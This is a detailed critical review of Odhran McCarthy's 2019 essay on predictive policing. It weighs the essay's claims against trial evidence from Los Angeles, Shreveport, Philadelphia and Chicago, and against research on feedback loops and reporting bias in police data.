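# Odhran McCarthy's essay "Turning the Tide on Crime with Predictive Policing" (2019)

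## The essay, its author and its argument

Predictive policing means using data analysis to forecast crime so that police can act on the forecast. *Turning the Tide on Crime with Predictive Policing* (2019) is an essay of a little over a thousand words by Odhran James McCarthy, then a project officer at the United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI). McCarthy argues that predictive policing could transform police work, but that its risks will outweigh its benefits if the data are biased. He also argues that police should make their use of it fair, accountable, transparent and explainable.

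McCarthy has a background in international law and the law of international organisations and studied at Cork, Marburg and Groningen, according to AAST's *Speaker Details*, a speaker's page from the Arab Academy for Science, Technology and Maritime Transport. In 2019 he supported the work of UNICRI's Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics, which the institute had opened in The Hague in 2017. By October 2025 he was UNICRI's New York liaison officer and its programme officer for AI, according to Report's *UNICRI* (2025), an interview published by the Azerbaijani news agency Report.

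The United Nations University Centre for Policy Research, a think tank within the UN system, published the essay on its website on 26 February 2019. Two days later, the university's magazine *Our World* published a nearly identical version. The essay was part of a series called AI & Global Governance, which the centre had started under a mandate from the UN Secretary-General's Strategy on New Technologies. Eleonore Pauwels, a research fellow at the centre, led the series. Its launch statement, United Nations University's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Governance*, invited researchers, officials and companies to contribute, in the hope that their ideas would help UN member states and agencies work out their roles in governing AI. United Nations University lists three themes for the contributions: AI's effect on the global order, the governance of AI, and scenarios for its future. Both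 versions carry a notice that the opinions are the author's own, so the essay is not a statement of UN policy.

### The Singapore meeting and its report

Much of the essay's material overlaps with that of a meeting McCarthy had worked on the year before. On 11 and 12 July 2018, UNICRI and INTERPOL, the international police organisation, held what they called the first global meeting on the opportunities and risks of AI and robotics for law enforcement. UNICRI's *Tackling future policing challenges with AI and robotics* (2018) describes companies demonstrating facial recognition and incident-prediction software, and the Singapore police talking about their patrol robots. According to INTERPOL's *Tackling future policing challenges with AI robotics*, participants also discussed how to keep AI fair, explainable and transparent and how to balance security against privacy, and they asked for another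 meeting on those questions.

UNICRI and INTERPOL wrote up the meeting in *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics for Law Enforcement* (2019). Of the 47 participants, 25 came from law enforcement agencies in 13 countries, 14 from industry, five from universities and three from civil society. The report lists no national delegation from the United States, where most of the cases in McCarthy's essay come from. Participants sorted their projects by stage of development. Software for forecasting protests and crimes was a prototype, predictive policing systems for allocating resources were under evaluation, and one "crime anticipation system" already had approval for use. Participants mentioned prediction and analysis more often than any other kind of application.

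The report's acknowledgements credit McCarthy, along with Kevin Anthony of INTERPOL, with substantive support for the meeting and the preparation of the report. UNICRI's *New Report* (2019) announced the report on 21 March, a little over three weeks after the essay appeared. UNICRI presented it on 2 April at UN headquarters in New York. UNICRI's *High-Level Event* (2019) lists PredPol, a seller of crime-forecasting software mentioned in McCarthy's essay, among the organisations represented there.

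McCarthy's essay closely resembles the report by UNICRI and INTERPOL. Both describe law enforcement as an "information-based activity" and argue from this that AI is useful to it. McCarthy's examples are detecting shoplifters' suspicious behaviour, fining online scammers, locating stolen cars and analysing written evidence, all of which appear in the report's catalogue of projects and ideas. McCarthy, like UNICRI and INTERPOL, wants police AI to be fair, accountable, transparent and explainable. Because he helped to prepare the report, its agreement with the essay does not independently support the essay's claims. It does show that those claims were close to the view of the institutions he worked with, despite the notice about personal opinions.

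### Forecasting places and forecasting people

The term "predictive policing" has a broader meaning than McCarthy gives it. In *Predictive policing*, a book from the American research organisation RAND, Perry (2013) applies it to any analytical technique that identifies targets for police intervention, whether to prevent crime, solve past crimes or identify potential offenders and victims. A research brief on the RAND study, *Predictive Policing*, divides the methods into four groups by what they predict: the locations of crime, people at high risk of offending, the perpetrators of past crimes, and likely victims.

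The most important distinction for judging the essay is between place-based and person-based prediction. Place-based prediction forecasts where and when crimes are likely to occur. The crime anticipation system at the Singapore meeting did this so that police could plan their presence. Person-based prediction forecasts which individuals are likely to commit a crime or fall victim to one. London's Metropolitan Police has a person-based tool called the Violence Harm Assessment. TheHub.news' *How Discriminatory Data Powers Predictive Policing Across the UK*, citing research by Amnesty International, reports that the tool can profile people who have never committed an offence.

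Police forces often use both place-based and person-based prediction. Amnesty International's *UK*, a summary of that research from 2025, reports that at least 33 British forces had used predictive systems. Of these, 32 had used them for places and 11 for individuals, so at least ten had used both. The European Union's AI Act now prohibits AI systems that predict a person's offending solely from profiling or an assessment of personality. The ban does not cover forecasts about locations as long as they involve no individual profiling, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains.

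McCarthy defines predictive policing as place-based, forecasting when, where and what types of crime are most likely. He introduces it through the film *Minority Report*, in which police arrest people for murders that psychics have foreseen, and says that the real version does not involve "precogs" identifying who will commit a crime. His definition was narrower than the usage around him. UNICRI and INTERPOL record a proposal at Singapore to predict which individuals were at risk of radicalisation. The introduction to Global Initiative (2018), an interview with Irakli Beridze, the head of McCarthy's centre, describes predictive policing as estimating individuals' likely criminal behaviour as well as anticipating high levels of crime.

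McCarthy also departs from the definition. Two paragraphs after it, he discusses software that might predict from facial expressions who may commit a crime, and his main evidence of bias concerns a tool that scored individual defendants for judges. A good part of his case for caution therefore rests on a system for rating people, although the definition would lead a reader to expect an essay about crime maps.

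### The argument step by step

The essay is advocacy for a general audience and has no footnotes. Its argument has the following steps, some firmer than others.

1. Policing depends on information about human behaviour, and AI can acquire, process and analyse such information quickly and in huge quantities. McCarthy concludes, with no hedge, that AI is "a perfect partner for law enforcement".

2. Forecasting would let police get ahead of crime where they have traditionally reacted to it. McCarthy partly reports other people's enthusiasm here: predictive policing, he says, is often considered the "Holy Grail" in the fight against organised crime. Organised crime does not come up again.

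3. Police departments feed an algorithm with the type, location, date and time of past crimes. The algorithm produces a forecast, and police can then send officers when and where they "may be most needed". McCarthy presents this as a plain description of how the tools work.

4. Adoption has begun and will probably spread. No country yet has a national programme, McCarthy writes, but he names American cities and six other countries with local trials or deployments. For the six he is careful to say only that police "are reported" to have used such tools.

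5. Machine vision could take the idea further, by picking out potential offenders in a crowd or reading guilt in a face. McCarthy offers this as a possibility and raises no specific objection to it.

6. Nobody has settled whether predictive policing reduces crime rates; "the jury is still out". McCarthy thinks all the same that most people would accept that a tool for fighting crime more efficiently is "probably" in society's interest, which makes it a logical area for research and development.

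7. Bias stands at the top of the list of risks. If the training data come from biased policing, the forecast "will also bear this bias". McCarthy's evidence is the news organisation ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, a tool that judges used in assessing whether offenders would reoffend; ProPublica concluded that the data appeared to be biased against minorities. He is more tentative about the effects on policing. Bias "could" change how officers see a community and influence decisions about arrests and force. It "may" lead to over-policing in some communities and to under-policing in others, where people need the police but do not feel comfortable calling them.

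8. Outsiders often cannot see how the tools generate a prediction or what police do with it. Together with bias, this could damage the rule of law, human rights and public faith in the police. McCarthy points to legal cases against police departments in four American cities.

9. Predictive policing "can be" a game-changing technology, one that gives police their first chance in history to "turn the tide on crime". If its data are biased, however, "the risks will trump any benefits".

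10. It is still early, and police should address these problems now. Their use of the tools should be fair, accountable, transparent and explainable, and the people whom the tools affect should have a say in developing and deploying them.

11. Police arguably tend to favour security over privacy, which makes them the "edge case" for the ethical use of AI. If they can take the lead, other communities "will follow".

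Midway through the essay, McCarthy grants that predictive policing's effect on crime rates is unknown. By the end, McCarthy says the technology offers police an opportunity they have never had in history, but presents no new evidence to support this larger claim.

The sentence about risks trumping benefits matters more, because it is a conditional and McCarthy never says whether its condition holds. A police chief who trusts the force's records can accept it and keep using the tools, but a critic who believes that all police records carry some bias can conclude from it that police should not use them at all, since it allows for no benefit large enough to compensate. McCarthy does not discuss a ban or a moratorium, nor how much bias would be too much. His proposals make sense only if police can find the bias in their data and either remove it or keep it from doing harm, and the essay offers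 no evidence on whether they can.

The last step is also bolder than the equivalent step in the Singapore report. UNICRI and INTERPOL call law enforcement a "test case", and write that if it takes the lead, sets norms and establishes councils or other bodies for the ethical use of AI, other communities "may follow". McCarthy leaves out the norms and councils and changes "may" to "will". Neither text gives an example of another profession copying the ethics of the police, so "may" seems to be the strongest wording that either can support.

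### What the essay does not contain

Nearly all of the essay's advice is for police. McCarthy wants them to address bias, make their use of the tools fair and open, and set an example. McCarthy makes no separate recommendations to governments, legislatures or the UN, although the series was meant to help member states and UN agencies think about their role in governing AI. McCarthy also gives no instructions to the companies that build the tools.

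McCarthy's proposal to give affected people a say goes further than the Singapore report, which asks police to communicate their use of AI effectively to communities. Police can explain a decision to a community without giving it any influence over that decision. But McCarthy gives the idea only one sentence, and he does not say who would speak for a neighbourhood, at what stage, or what would happen if the residents said no.

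The essay has little legal content for an author trained in international law. It mentions human rights and the rule of law once, together, as things that opaque and biased tools could jeopardise, and privacy once, in the remark about what police tend to value. McCarthy cites no treaty, identifies no particular right and proposes no test for deciding when a forecast would infringe one. UNICRI and INTERPOL go somewhat further. They ground the right to privacy in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and they spell out fairness as respect for due process, the presumption of innocence, freedom of expression and freedom from discrimination.

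They also briefly define the other three qualities, which McCarthy leaves undefined. Accountability should be a culture at the institutional level. Transparency means that the system's path to a conclusion must not be a "black box", and explainability means that human users can understand its decisions and actions. These definitions are still aims more than procedures, and a police force would have found little in either text about what to check before buying a forecasting tool. UNICRI and INTERPOL published a second report, *Towards Responsible AI Innovation*, in May 2020, and later a toolkit for police.

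## What predictive policing promises, and whether it reduces crime

McCarthy argues that predictive policing lets police send officers where and when crime is most likely. This reduces crime only if the forecasts improve on what police already know and the officers who act on them prevent crimes that would otherwise have happened. There is better evidence that the forecasts improve on what police know than that acting on them prevents crime.

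### How the software makes a forecast

McCarthy writes that police feed an algorithm the type, location, date and time of past crimes. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes a model that uses exactly these inputs. George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, who both worked on the paper, co-founded PredPol.

The software divides a police area into squares of 150 by 150 metres, roughly a city block. When police record a crime of a type they want to forecast, such as burglary, the software uses the address to place it in a square. Every morning it calculates a crime rate for each square and marks the 20 highest on a map for each shift. The rate has two parts: a background rate, which is high where there was a lot of crime over the past year, and a temporary rise after each recent crime, which fades with time. Seismologists use the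 same kind of model for earthquakes and their aftershocks. In symbols, the rate in square n at time t is

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μₙ is the background rate, and the sum runs over all earlier crimes in the square, which occurred at times tᵢ. Each crime sets off an average of θ further crimes, and this effect fades at rate ω.

If θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day, each burglary adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to the daily rate, and this addition shrinks by about a tenth every day. Square A has a long history of burglary but has had none for a month. Square B is normally safer but has had three burglaries this week, which together add 0.02 × (0.905 + 0.819 + 0.670) = 0.048 to its daily rate.

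| | Square A | Square B |
|---|---|---|
| Background rate (burglaries per day) | 0.050 | 0.020 |
| Recent burglaries | 30 days ago | 1, 2 and 4 days ago |
| Temporary rise | 0.001 | 0.048 |
| Rate today | 0.051 | 0.068 |
| Rate after ten more days without a burglary | 0.050 | 0.038 |

Police with one spare car would send it to B today and to A ten days later. The forecast ranks places by risk, but on most days even the top-ranked place has no burglary. The chance of one in B today is less than 7%.

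The software estimates θ, ω and the background rates from the previous 365 days of crime reports. It first calculates how likely each crime is to be an "aftershock". If a burglary happened in B today, the background would account for 0.020 of the rate of 0.068, so the model would give a 29% chance that the burglary was unrelated to the earlier ones. The software then recalculates the parameters from these probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

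In practice, the forecast depends mostly on the background rate. In one Los Angeles division, 97% of the squares flagged for a given shift were flagged again the next day, and 62% were still flagged a month later. The forecast therefore mostly showed places with long-standing problems, which experienced officers might be expected to know.

Other products use more than McCarthy's four inputs. The inputs available to HunchLab, a rival program, include the distance to schools and hospitals, household income, rents and the share of vacant houses (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020, *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*).

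### Forecasting who will offend

McCarthy says that real predictive policing does not involve "precogs" identifying who will commit a crime. This description fits the model above, which contains no information about people, but it did not fit the predictive policing used in Chicago, which McCarthy lists as a user.

Chicago's police began scoring individuals in 2012, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020). Their Strategic Subject List estimated how likely a person was to be the victim or the offender in a shooting within the next 18 months. Later versions used factors such as age at the latest arrest, arrests for weapons offences and past injuries from shootings. The police scored everyone they had arrested in the preceding four years, even if the arrest had nothing to do with violence, and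 by July 2018 the list covered 399,412 people. People who had been shot but never arrested received no score. The police launched a revised model on 9 January 2019, less than seven weeks before McCarthy's essay appeared.

The police used the scores to help decide whom to offer social support, but commanders may also have used them to help select repeat offenders for tougher prosecution. Many of the scores were out of date, because nobody updated them between August 2016 and the launch of the new model. Some officers also misunderstood them. One district commander told the Chicago Office of Inspector General that about 95% of the people on the list were gang members or associates, but the police had confirmed gang membership for 16.3%. The department shut the programme down on 1 November 2019.

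The scores estimated risk for likely victims as well as likely offenders and did not predict particular crimes, so McCarthy is right that this was not *Minority Report*. But the scores did single out individuals, which McCarthy's description rules out.

McCarthy later suggests that police might one day predict who may commit a crime from "facial expressions that might indicate guilt", which does not fit the description either. He offers no evidence that software can do this, and none of the forecasting systems in the studies below used images of faces. People feel guilt about something they have already done, or believe they have done. Even if a camera could detect guilt reliably, McCarthy does not explain how this would help police predict a future crime.

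### Who was using it, and what became of it

McCarthy's figure of approximately 40 American agencies using PredPol is about right. Reporters at The Markup found almost three years of the company's predictions on an unprotected server and analysed those for 38 police departments (*Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes*, 2023).

In the text that United Nations University published, McCarthy says that Palantir, an American data-analysis company, developed and tested predictive policing tools in Chicago, Los Angeles, New Orleans and New York. In Chicago, however, a research team at the Illinois Institute of Technology, not Palantir, built all six versions of the models that scored individuals. Palantir may have supplied the city with something else.

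McCarthy also mentions a Japanese plan for a national system before the 2020 Tokyo Olympics, and a newly approved British programme that "could" reach every police force. Both were intentions, so they are weak evidence of how widely police had adopted predictive policing. Amnesty International later counted at least 33 British forces with a predictive system of any kind, which shows that forecasting did spread in Britain, but not that this programme reached those forces.

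Two of the best-known systems in the United States are gone. Chicago dropped its scores a little over eight months after the essay. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, and The Markup reported that it was due to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, a police technology company that had already bought HunchLab, hired Geolitica's engineers and took over its customers, but said it had not bought any of the code for predicting crime. Police Chief Magazine's *Research in Brief* describes predictive policing as having been "all the rage" a few years earlier. McCarthy expected the list of users to grow, and it did in some places, but American police also abandoned tools that were in use when he wrote.

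### Are the forecasts accurate?

The best evidence that the software can forecast crime comes from tests in which Mohler and colleagues compared it with professional crime analysts. In early 2013, the algorithm and an analyst in Kent, England, each chose 20 squares per shift in two police divisions, Maidstone and Sevenoaks. Patrol officers did not receive the predictions, so police activity could not affect the result. In Maidstone, 9.8% of the target crimes happened in the algorithm's squares and 6.8% in the analyst's. The figures for Sevenoaks were 6.8% and 4.0%. In a similar test in the Southwest division of Los Angeles, they were 4.7% and 2.1%.

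These are real improvements, and the squares were tiny. Those in Maidstone covered 0.11% of the land. Still, more than 90% of the crimes happened outside them. The analysts were also fairly easy to beat, since they did no better than a simple map of the previous seven days' crimes. Mohler and colleagues showed that their algorithm beat maps of the last three and seven days, but their trial did not test it against a plain map of the past year. That map would have been harder to beat, because the forecast changed so little from day to day. They do cite earlier studies on historical data in which statistical models beat ordinary hot-spot maps.

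PredPol's record in Plainfield, New Jersey, looks much worse. For The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), reporters checked 23,631 predictions from 2018 against the city's crime reports, leaving out the few locations officers had visited. Fewer than 0.5% of the predictions matched a reported crime of the predicted type, in the predicted place and shift, and only 0.1% of the burglary predictions did.

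The headline figure is unfairly low, because the software made about 80 predictions a day for a city that recorded only 336 crimes of the relevant types in almost ten months. Even if each crime had fallen in a different predicted square, the success rate would have been only 1.4%. A fairer measure is the share of crimes the software predicted, which was 34 of 336, or 10%. The Markup judged this only slightly better than throwing darts at a map. Reported crimes are also an incomplete test, because victims often do not go to the police.

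In Plainfield, a daily list of 80 places, nearly all of which would be quiet, did little to help a police chief decide where to send a car. The police there said they had rarely if ever used it. In Elgin, Illinois, police chief Ana Lalley wrote in 2019 that many officers thought their own experience led them to similar predictions.

### Do the forecasts reduce crime?

A better forecast does not necessarily reduce crime. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) explain in *Predictions put into practice* that the forecast may be too vague to act on, officers may ignore it, or their response may not work. A large relative improvement can also make little practical difference. If a new method raised the number of future killers identified from 1 to 6 in every 100,000 people, that would be a 500% improvement, but police would have to intervene with 100,000 people to reach those six.

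The most favourable result for place-based prediction comes from Los Angeles, where Mohler and colleagues ran a field trial in three divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. On each of 510 days, officers received either the algorithm's map or an analyst's, chosen at random. The maps looked the same, and officers did not know that there were two kinds. They were told to spend any spare time in the marked squares. The researchers reported that patrols based on the algorithm reduced burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles by an average of 7.4%, while patrols based on the analysts' maps had no statistically significant effect.

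The 7.4% comes from a regression, a statistical estimate of how the number of crimes varied with the minutes officers spent in the squares, rather than from a comparison of the two sets of days. Crime was lower by about one offence for every 1,000 minutes officers spent in the algorithm's squares. At average patrol levels, this amounts to 4.3 fewer crimes a week per division than the estimated 58 if nobody had patrolled the squares. The experiment randomised which map officers had, but not how long they spent in the squares. Officers have less spare time on days with many calls, which may also be days with more crime, so some of the relationship could exist even if the patrols deterred nobody.

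A direct comparison of the days shows little difference in crime. The Foothill division had 346 target crimes on 62 days with the algorithm's map and 347 on 62 days with the analyst's. In North Hollywood the daily averages were 8.7 and 8.9. The estimated effect per minute of patrol was about twice as large for the algorithm as for the analysts, but the difference between the two estimates is well within their combined margin of error. The trial is therefore good evidence that the algorithm forecast crime better than the analysts did, but weak evidence that using its forecasts reduced crime more. CEBCP's *Micro Places*, an entry in a database that grades policing research, is more favorable, rating the study "very rigorous" and the method "effective".

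RAND, which had no product to sell, ran an experiment in Shreveport, Louisiana, to test whether predictive policing reduces crime. In 2012 three police districts received maps of blocks where a statistical model predicted property crime over the next month, while three similar districts used ordinary maps of recent crime. Both groups had overtime money for extra operations. RAND found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with the predictive maps.

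This does not prove that the maps were useless, because six districts are too few to detect anything but a large effect and the police did not carry out the plan as intended. They never held the planned monthly meetings to agree on tactics, and the hours they put in fell by more than 60% over the experiment. In the first four months, when effort was high, property crime in two of the three districts fell by 35% relative to their comparison districts. But the command that ran both districts put in far more work than the third district's command and had its own way of questioning people and following up crimes, so the fall may be due more to that work than to the map.

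The Philadelphia experiment tested different ways of using a forecast. In 2015, Ratcliffe and colleagues randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups. In the first group, officers heard about the predicted areas at the start of their shift. The second group also had a marked police car that patrolled only those areas, the third had an unmarked car instead, and the fourth carried on as normal. Over three months, areas with a marked car had 31% fewer property crimes than expected. The other two approaches brought no reduction. None of the approaches showed a benefit in a second phase, which focused on violent crime.

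The 31% reduction is based on very few crimes. In the districts that carried on as normal, the predicted areas and the blocks around them had about one property crime a week during the hours of the experiment. The result is compatible with anything from a 73% fall to a 78% rise, and Ratcliffe and colleagues call the evidence modest. They also doubt that the reduction was big enough to affect property crime across a district. Because the comparison districts had no extra car, the experiment cannot show whether the forecast mattered. A marked car might have done as much good on blocks that an officer had picked from memory.

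The main study of person-based prediction examined Chicago's first list, from 2013, which named 426 people at high risk of gun violence. Saunders and colleagues compared them with similar people who were not on it. Being on the list did not change people's likelihood of being shot or killed, but it made them more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suspect that some officers used the list to find suspects after shootings. This was not a randomised trial, so hidden differences between the groups could have affected the result. John Hollywood, one of the researchers, blamed the failure more on how the police carried out the programme than on the idea of prediction (Fortune, 2016). He could be right, but Chicago did little to find out. According to the city's Office of Inspector General, nobody evaluated versions two to five of the model.

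"The jury is still out" was a fair verdict on place-based prediction in February 2019, when the evidence was one disputed success and one inconclusive failure. The Philadelphia results a year later did not settle the question. The verdict was generous to person-based prediction, because the evidence available to McCarthy showed more arrests and no fewer victims. In July 2026, *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, an overview from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, still described the results of place-based prediction as mixed.

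### The "Holy Grail" and the turning tide

McCarthy reports that people often call predictive policing the "Holy Grail" in the fight against organised crime, but the tools in these studies targeted other crimes. The Los Angeles trial covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, Shreveport's covered property crime, and Plainfield's software added robbery, assault and gun crime. These crimes suit the method because they are fairly frequent, happen at a definite address and usually have a victim who may report them. Drug trafficking and extortion are much harder to predict this way, since the people involved often have good reasons not to call the police. Chicago's list came closest to targeting organised crime, because the police made it part of their strategy against gang violence, but researchers found no reduction in shootings there.

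Police had reduced crime by concentrating on high-risk places well before companies sold them forecasts, so the claim that they can now turn the tide on crime "for the first time in history" is wrong. In an earlier Philadelphia experiment, which Mohler and colleagues describe, researchers ranked places by their crime over the previous three years, and police sent foot patrols to those that ranked highest. Those places had 23% fewer crimes than comparable ones. Ratcliffe and colleagues cite a review in which 80% of police programmes aimed at such hot spots reported noteworthy reductions in crime and disorder. These programmes often used far more officers than a forecasting trial does, so their results do not show that old maps work better than new software.

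## Bias in police data

McCarthy's main objection to predictive policing is that police records reflect biased policing, so forecasts trained on them are biased too. When officers act on these forecasts, they over-police some communities, giving them more attention than their actual crime would justify, and under-police others, giving them less. The strength of the objection depends on how crimes get into the records.

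### How crimes get into the records

Police learn of crimes through reports from other people and through officers' own discoveries, and both sources can bias the data. Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016) explain in *To predict and serve?* that officers record more crime in the places they patrol most, and that people who distrust the police report less crime. Police also decide which complaints to record. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites research from Kensington, where police tended to reject complaints from white working-class residents, and people in racially mixed communities were less willing to complain.

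Even the founders of PredPol accept that policing can be biased. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, write that there is "little doubt" that racial disparities in policing outcomes exist. But victims and witnesses report about 80% of the crimes that reach the police, and officers on the scene report only about 6%, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models*. The proportions differ by offence, and few people report drug sales.

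### Two districts with equal crime

Suppose districts A and B have the same amount of crime, but past records show 60 crimes in A and 40 in B. Police have one patrol and send it to the district with more recorded crimes. The table shows the records after 20 days, depending on where new entries come from.

| Source of new records | District A | District B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 40 | 60% |
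| The patrol discovers 5 crimes a day in A | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| Victims report 5 crimes a day in each district | 160 | 140 | 53% |
| Victims report 5 a day in A and 2.5 a day in B | 160 | 90 | 64% |

When patrols supply the data, predictive policing creates a feedback loop. Police go where the forecast predicts crime, what they find there enters the records, and those records strengthen the next forecast for the same area. Another area may have just as much crime, but it goes unrecorded because police are not sent there.

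When the data come from victims who report equally often in A and B, the patrol still goes to A but adds nothing to the records. A's lead stays at 20 crimes until the old entries fall out of the period the software uses, and then it disappears. When victims in B report only half as often as those in A, A's share of the records climbs towards 67% and stays there. This bias lasts without a feedback loop, since the patrol's movements do not affect it.

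The example leaves out deterrence. If the patrol prevents burglaries in A, victims there report fewer of them, and the forecast shifts towards B.

### Feedback loops in simulations

Lum and Isaac tested the objection on drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without police data, they combined a 2011 national health survey with a synthetic population, which is a computer-generated population that matches the city's demographics. By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but in 2010 two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

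Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police's drug records for every day of 2011. It would have exposed black residents to targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at roughly the same rate. In another simulation, they assumed that officers would find 20% more crime in the targeted squares and added those crimes to the data. The gap between the predicted crime rate in those squares and the rate elsewhere kept growing. Because the 20% was an assumption, the simulation shows what happens if patrols raise recorded crime, but not how much they actually raise it.

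According to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol replied that it does not forecast drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. This is a good defence of the product, but in making it PredPol concedes McCarthy's point for drug crime. Others objected that PredPol uses crime reports, whereas the study used arrests. Lum answered in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were a version of the police's crime reports. The distinction matters little for drug offences, since officers probably initiate most of those reports.

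*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows mathematically when a feedback loop occurs. In its model, recorded crimes are balls in an urn. For the two districts above, the urn would start with 60 red balls for A and 40 black balls for B. Each day police draw a ball, send their officer to the matching district and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, police add another ball of the same colour.

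If both districts have equal crime, the long-run share of red balls is a random draw from a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the starting numbers, here Beta(60, 40). The share would usually settle between 50% and 70%, and police could patrol forever without learning that the districts have equal crime. A small difference in crime makes the problem worse. If a visit to A has a 10% chance of turning up a crime and a visit to B has an 11% chance, the model eventually sends practically every patrol to B.

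Ensign and colleagues used Lum and Isaac's data to simulate patrols in two areas of Oakland. The area with more crime should have received 56.7% of patrols but ended up with all of them. Giving residents' reports the same weight as officers' discoveries reduced the error but did not eliminate it, even with the reports assumed to be accurate.

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding discovered crimes in proportion to how often police visit. If officers spend 90% of their days in A, police drop 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in B. In the simulations, patrols then moved to about the right split. But police must sometimes visit each district, because if the only patrol always goes to A, the rule discards every crime the patrol discovers and police learn nothing about B. Ensign and colleagues also warn that the remedy might fail if reports and discoveries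 do not track actual crime.

### Arrests in Los Angeles

The main field evidence is more reassuring. Brantingham and colleagues later compared arrests in the Los Angeles trial on days with the algorithm's map and days with an analyst's. The table shows arrests inside the marked squares, with North Hollywood's figures adjusted for its smaller number of algorithm days.

| Division | Arrests, analyst's squares | Arrests, algorithm's squares | Arrests per 100 reported crimes, analyst's squares | Arrests per 100 reported crimes, algorithm's squares |
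|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Arrests in the squares roughly doubled under the algorithm, but the squares it chose also had two to three times as much reported crime. Arrests per reported crime fell in Foothill and did not change significantly elsewhere. Across whole divisions, neither the number of arrests nor the racial mix of those arrested differed significantly between days with the algorithm and days without it.

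The comparison addresses a narrower question than McCarthy's. It found no sign that the algorithm was more biased than human analysts, but the analysts could have been biased themselves, and Brantingham and colleagues say that it does not show whether the arrests were themselves biased. They had no data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest. Patrols also switched between the algorithm's maps and the analysts' maps from day to day, so both sets of maps drew on records shaped by both kinds of patrol. The trial therefore could not have revealed a feedback loop that builds up over months.

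Police also made too few arrests inside the squares to rule out a moderate effect. In Southwest, black people made up 70% of arrests in the analyst's squares and 76% in the algorithm's, a difference that chance could easily explain. But police arrested 158 black people in the algorithm's squares and 71 in the analyst's, and residents of those blocks might care more about that increase than about the unchanged arrest rate per crime.

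In the published version, Brantingham and colleagues disclose that PredPol's two founders were also its directors. Still, they claim only what the trial supports. They limit their conclusion to a model that used reports of a few property crimes, and say pessimism may be warranted if police forecast from arrests or from offences that officers have discretion over.

A trial in Pittsburgh also suggests that patrols may produce too few new records to drive much of a feedback loop. Officers there made four arrests in 20,000 patrols of predicted hot spots, according to Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*.

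### Under-policing where victims stay silent

McCarthy fears that communities reluctant to call the police will be under-policed. Akpinar and colleagues used a simulation of Bogotá, Colombia, to show that this can happen even if officers discover no crimes themselves and treat everyone fairly. Bogotá's chamber of commerce had surveyed about 10,000 residents on whether they had been victims of crime and whether they had told the police. The share of victims who reported ranged from 13% to 33% across the city's 19 districts.

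The researchers generated six years of artificial crimes to match the survey and removed those that victims would not have reported. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on about four years of the data and had it choose 50 one-kilometre squares a day, for 189 days. They repeated the whole process 50 times. A model that saw every crime gave each district about the right number of hot spots. The model that saw only reported crimes did not:

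- Usaquén had the highest rate of victims in the city and the lowest reporting rate, 13%. It received 20.4% as many hot spots as it should have.
- Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported, received 126.1% as many, or about three squares too many a day.
- A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15% reported, needed 2.7 times as much actual crime as one in Kennedy before the model selected it.

A simple moving average of past crimes had much the same problem, so the problem comes more from the data than from PredPol's kind of model. This is the best support for McCarthy's claim about under-policing, though the crimes were artificial and nobody has measured the same effect on real patrols.

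It is less clear which communities would lose out. McCarthy's wording suggests those with poor relations with the police, but American evidence does not clearly support this. Akpinar and colleagues cite research in which victims reported 44% of assaults by one black person on another, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial pairings. The same review found no consistent link between a neighbourhood's poverty and its reporting rate. Police would have to measure reporting in their own city to know which way their forecasts are biased.

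### British police forces

Amnesty International makes a much stronger version of McCarthy's argument in its 2025 report on British police. It argues that stop and search data and police intelligence are biased against poor and racialised communities, and that forecasts are "highly likely" to repeat this bias. It also argues that the resulting searches feed later forecasts (Computer Weekly's *UK police forces ‘supercharging racism’ with predictive policing* quotes the passage). A House of Lords committee described the same "vicious circle" in 2022, but the government largely rejected its findings.

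The National Police Chiefs' Council told Computer Weekly that the public would expect police to concentrate on areas with the most reported crime, and that patrols of hot spots deter serious violence. It also said that police were improving their data, and acknowledged that stop and search can be harmful, particularly to black people. This reply is reasonably convincing for forecasts built on victims' reports, but it does not address stop-and-search records, which exist only because an officer chose to stop someone. These records are the most likely to create a feedback loop, so Amnesty's argument is strongest for the forces that use them. Measuring the effect in Britain would require comparing forecasts with an independent measure of crime, as was done in Oakland.

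### Can police find and correct the bias?

Akpinar and colleagues tried to correct for unequal reporting in their simulation by dividing each forecast by its district's reporting rate. Most districts then received about the right number of hot spots, but often in the wrong squares, because a district's average does not show which streets the unreported crimes happened on. A proper correction would need separate surveys of hundreds of small areas.

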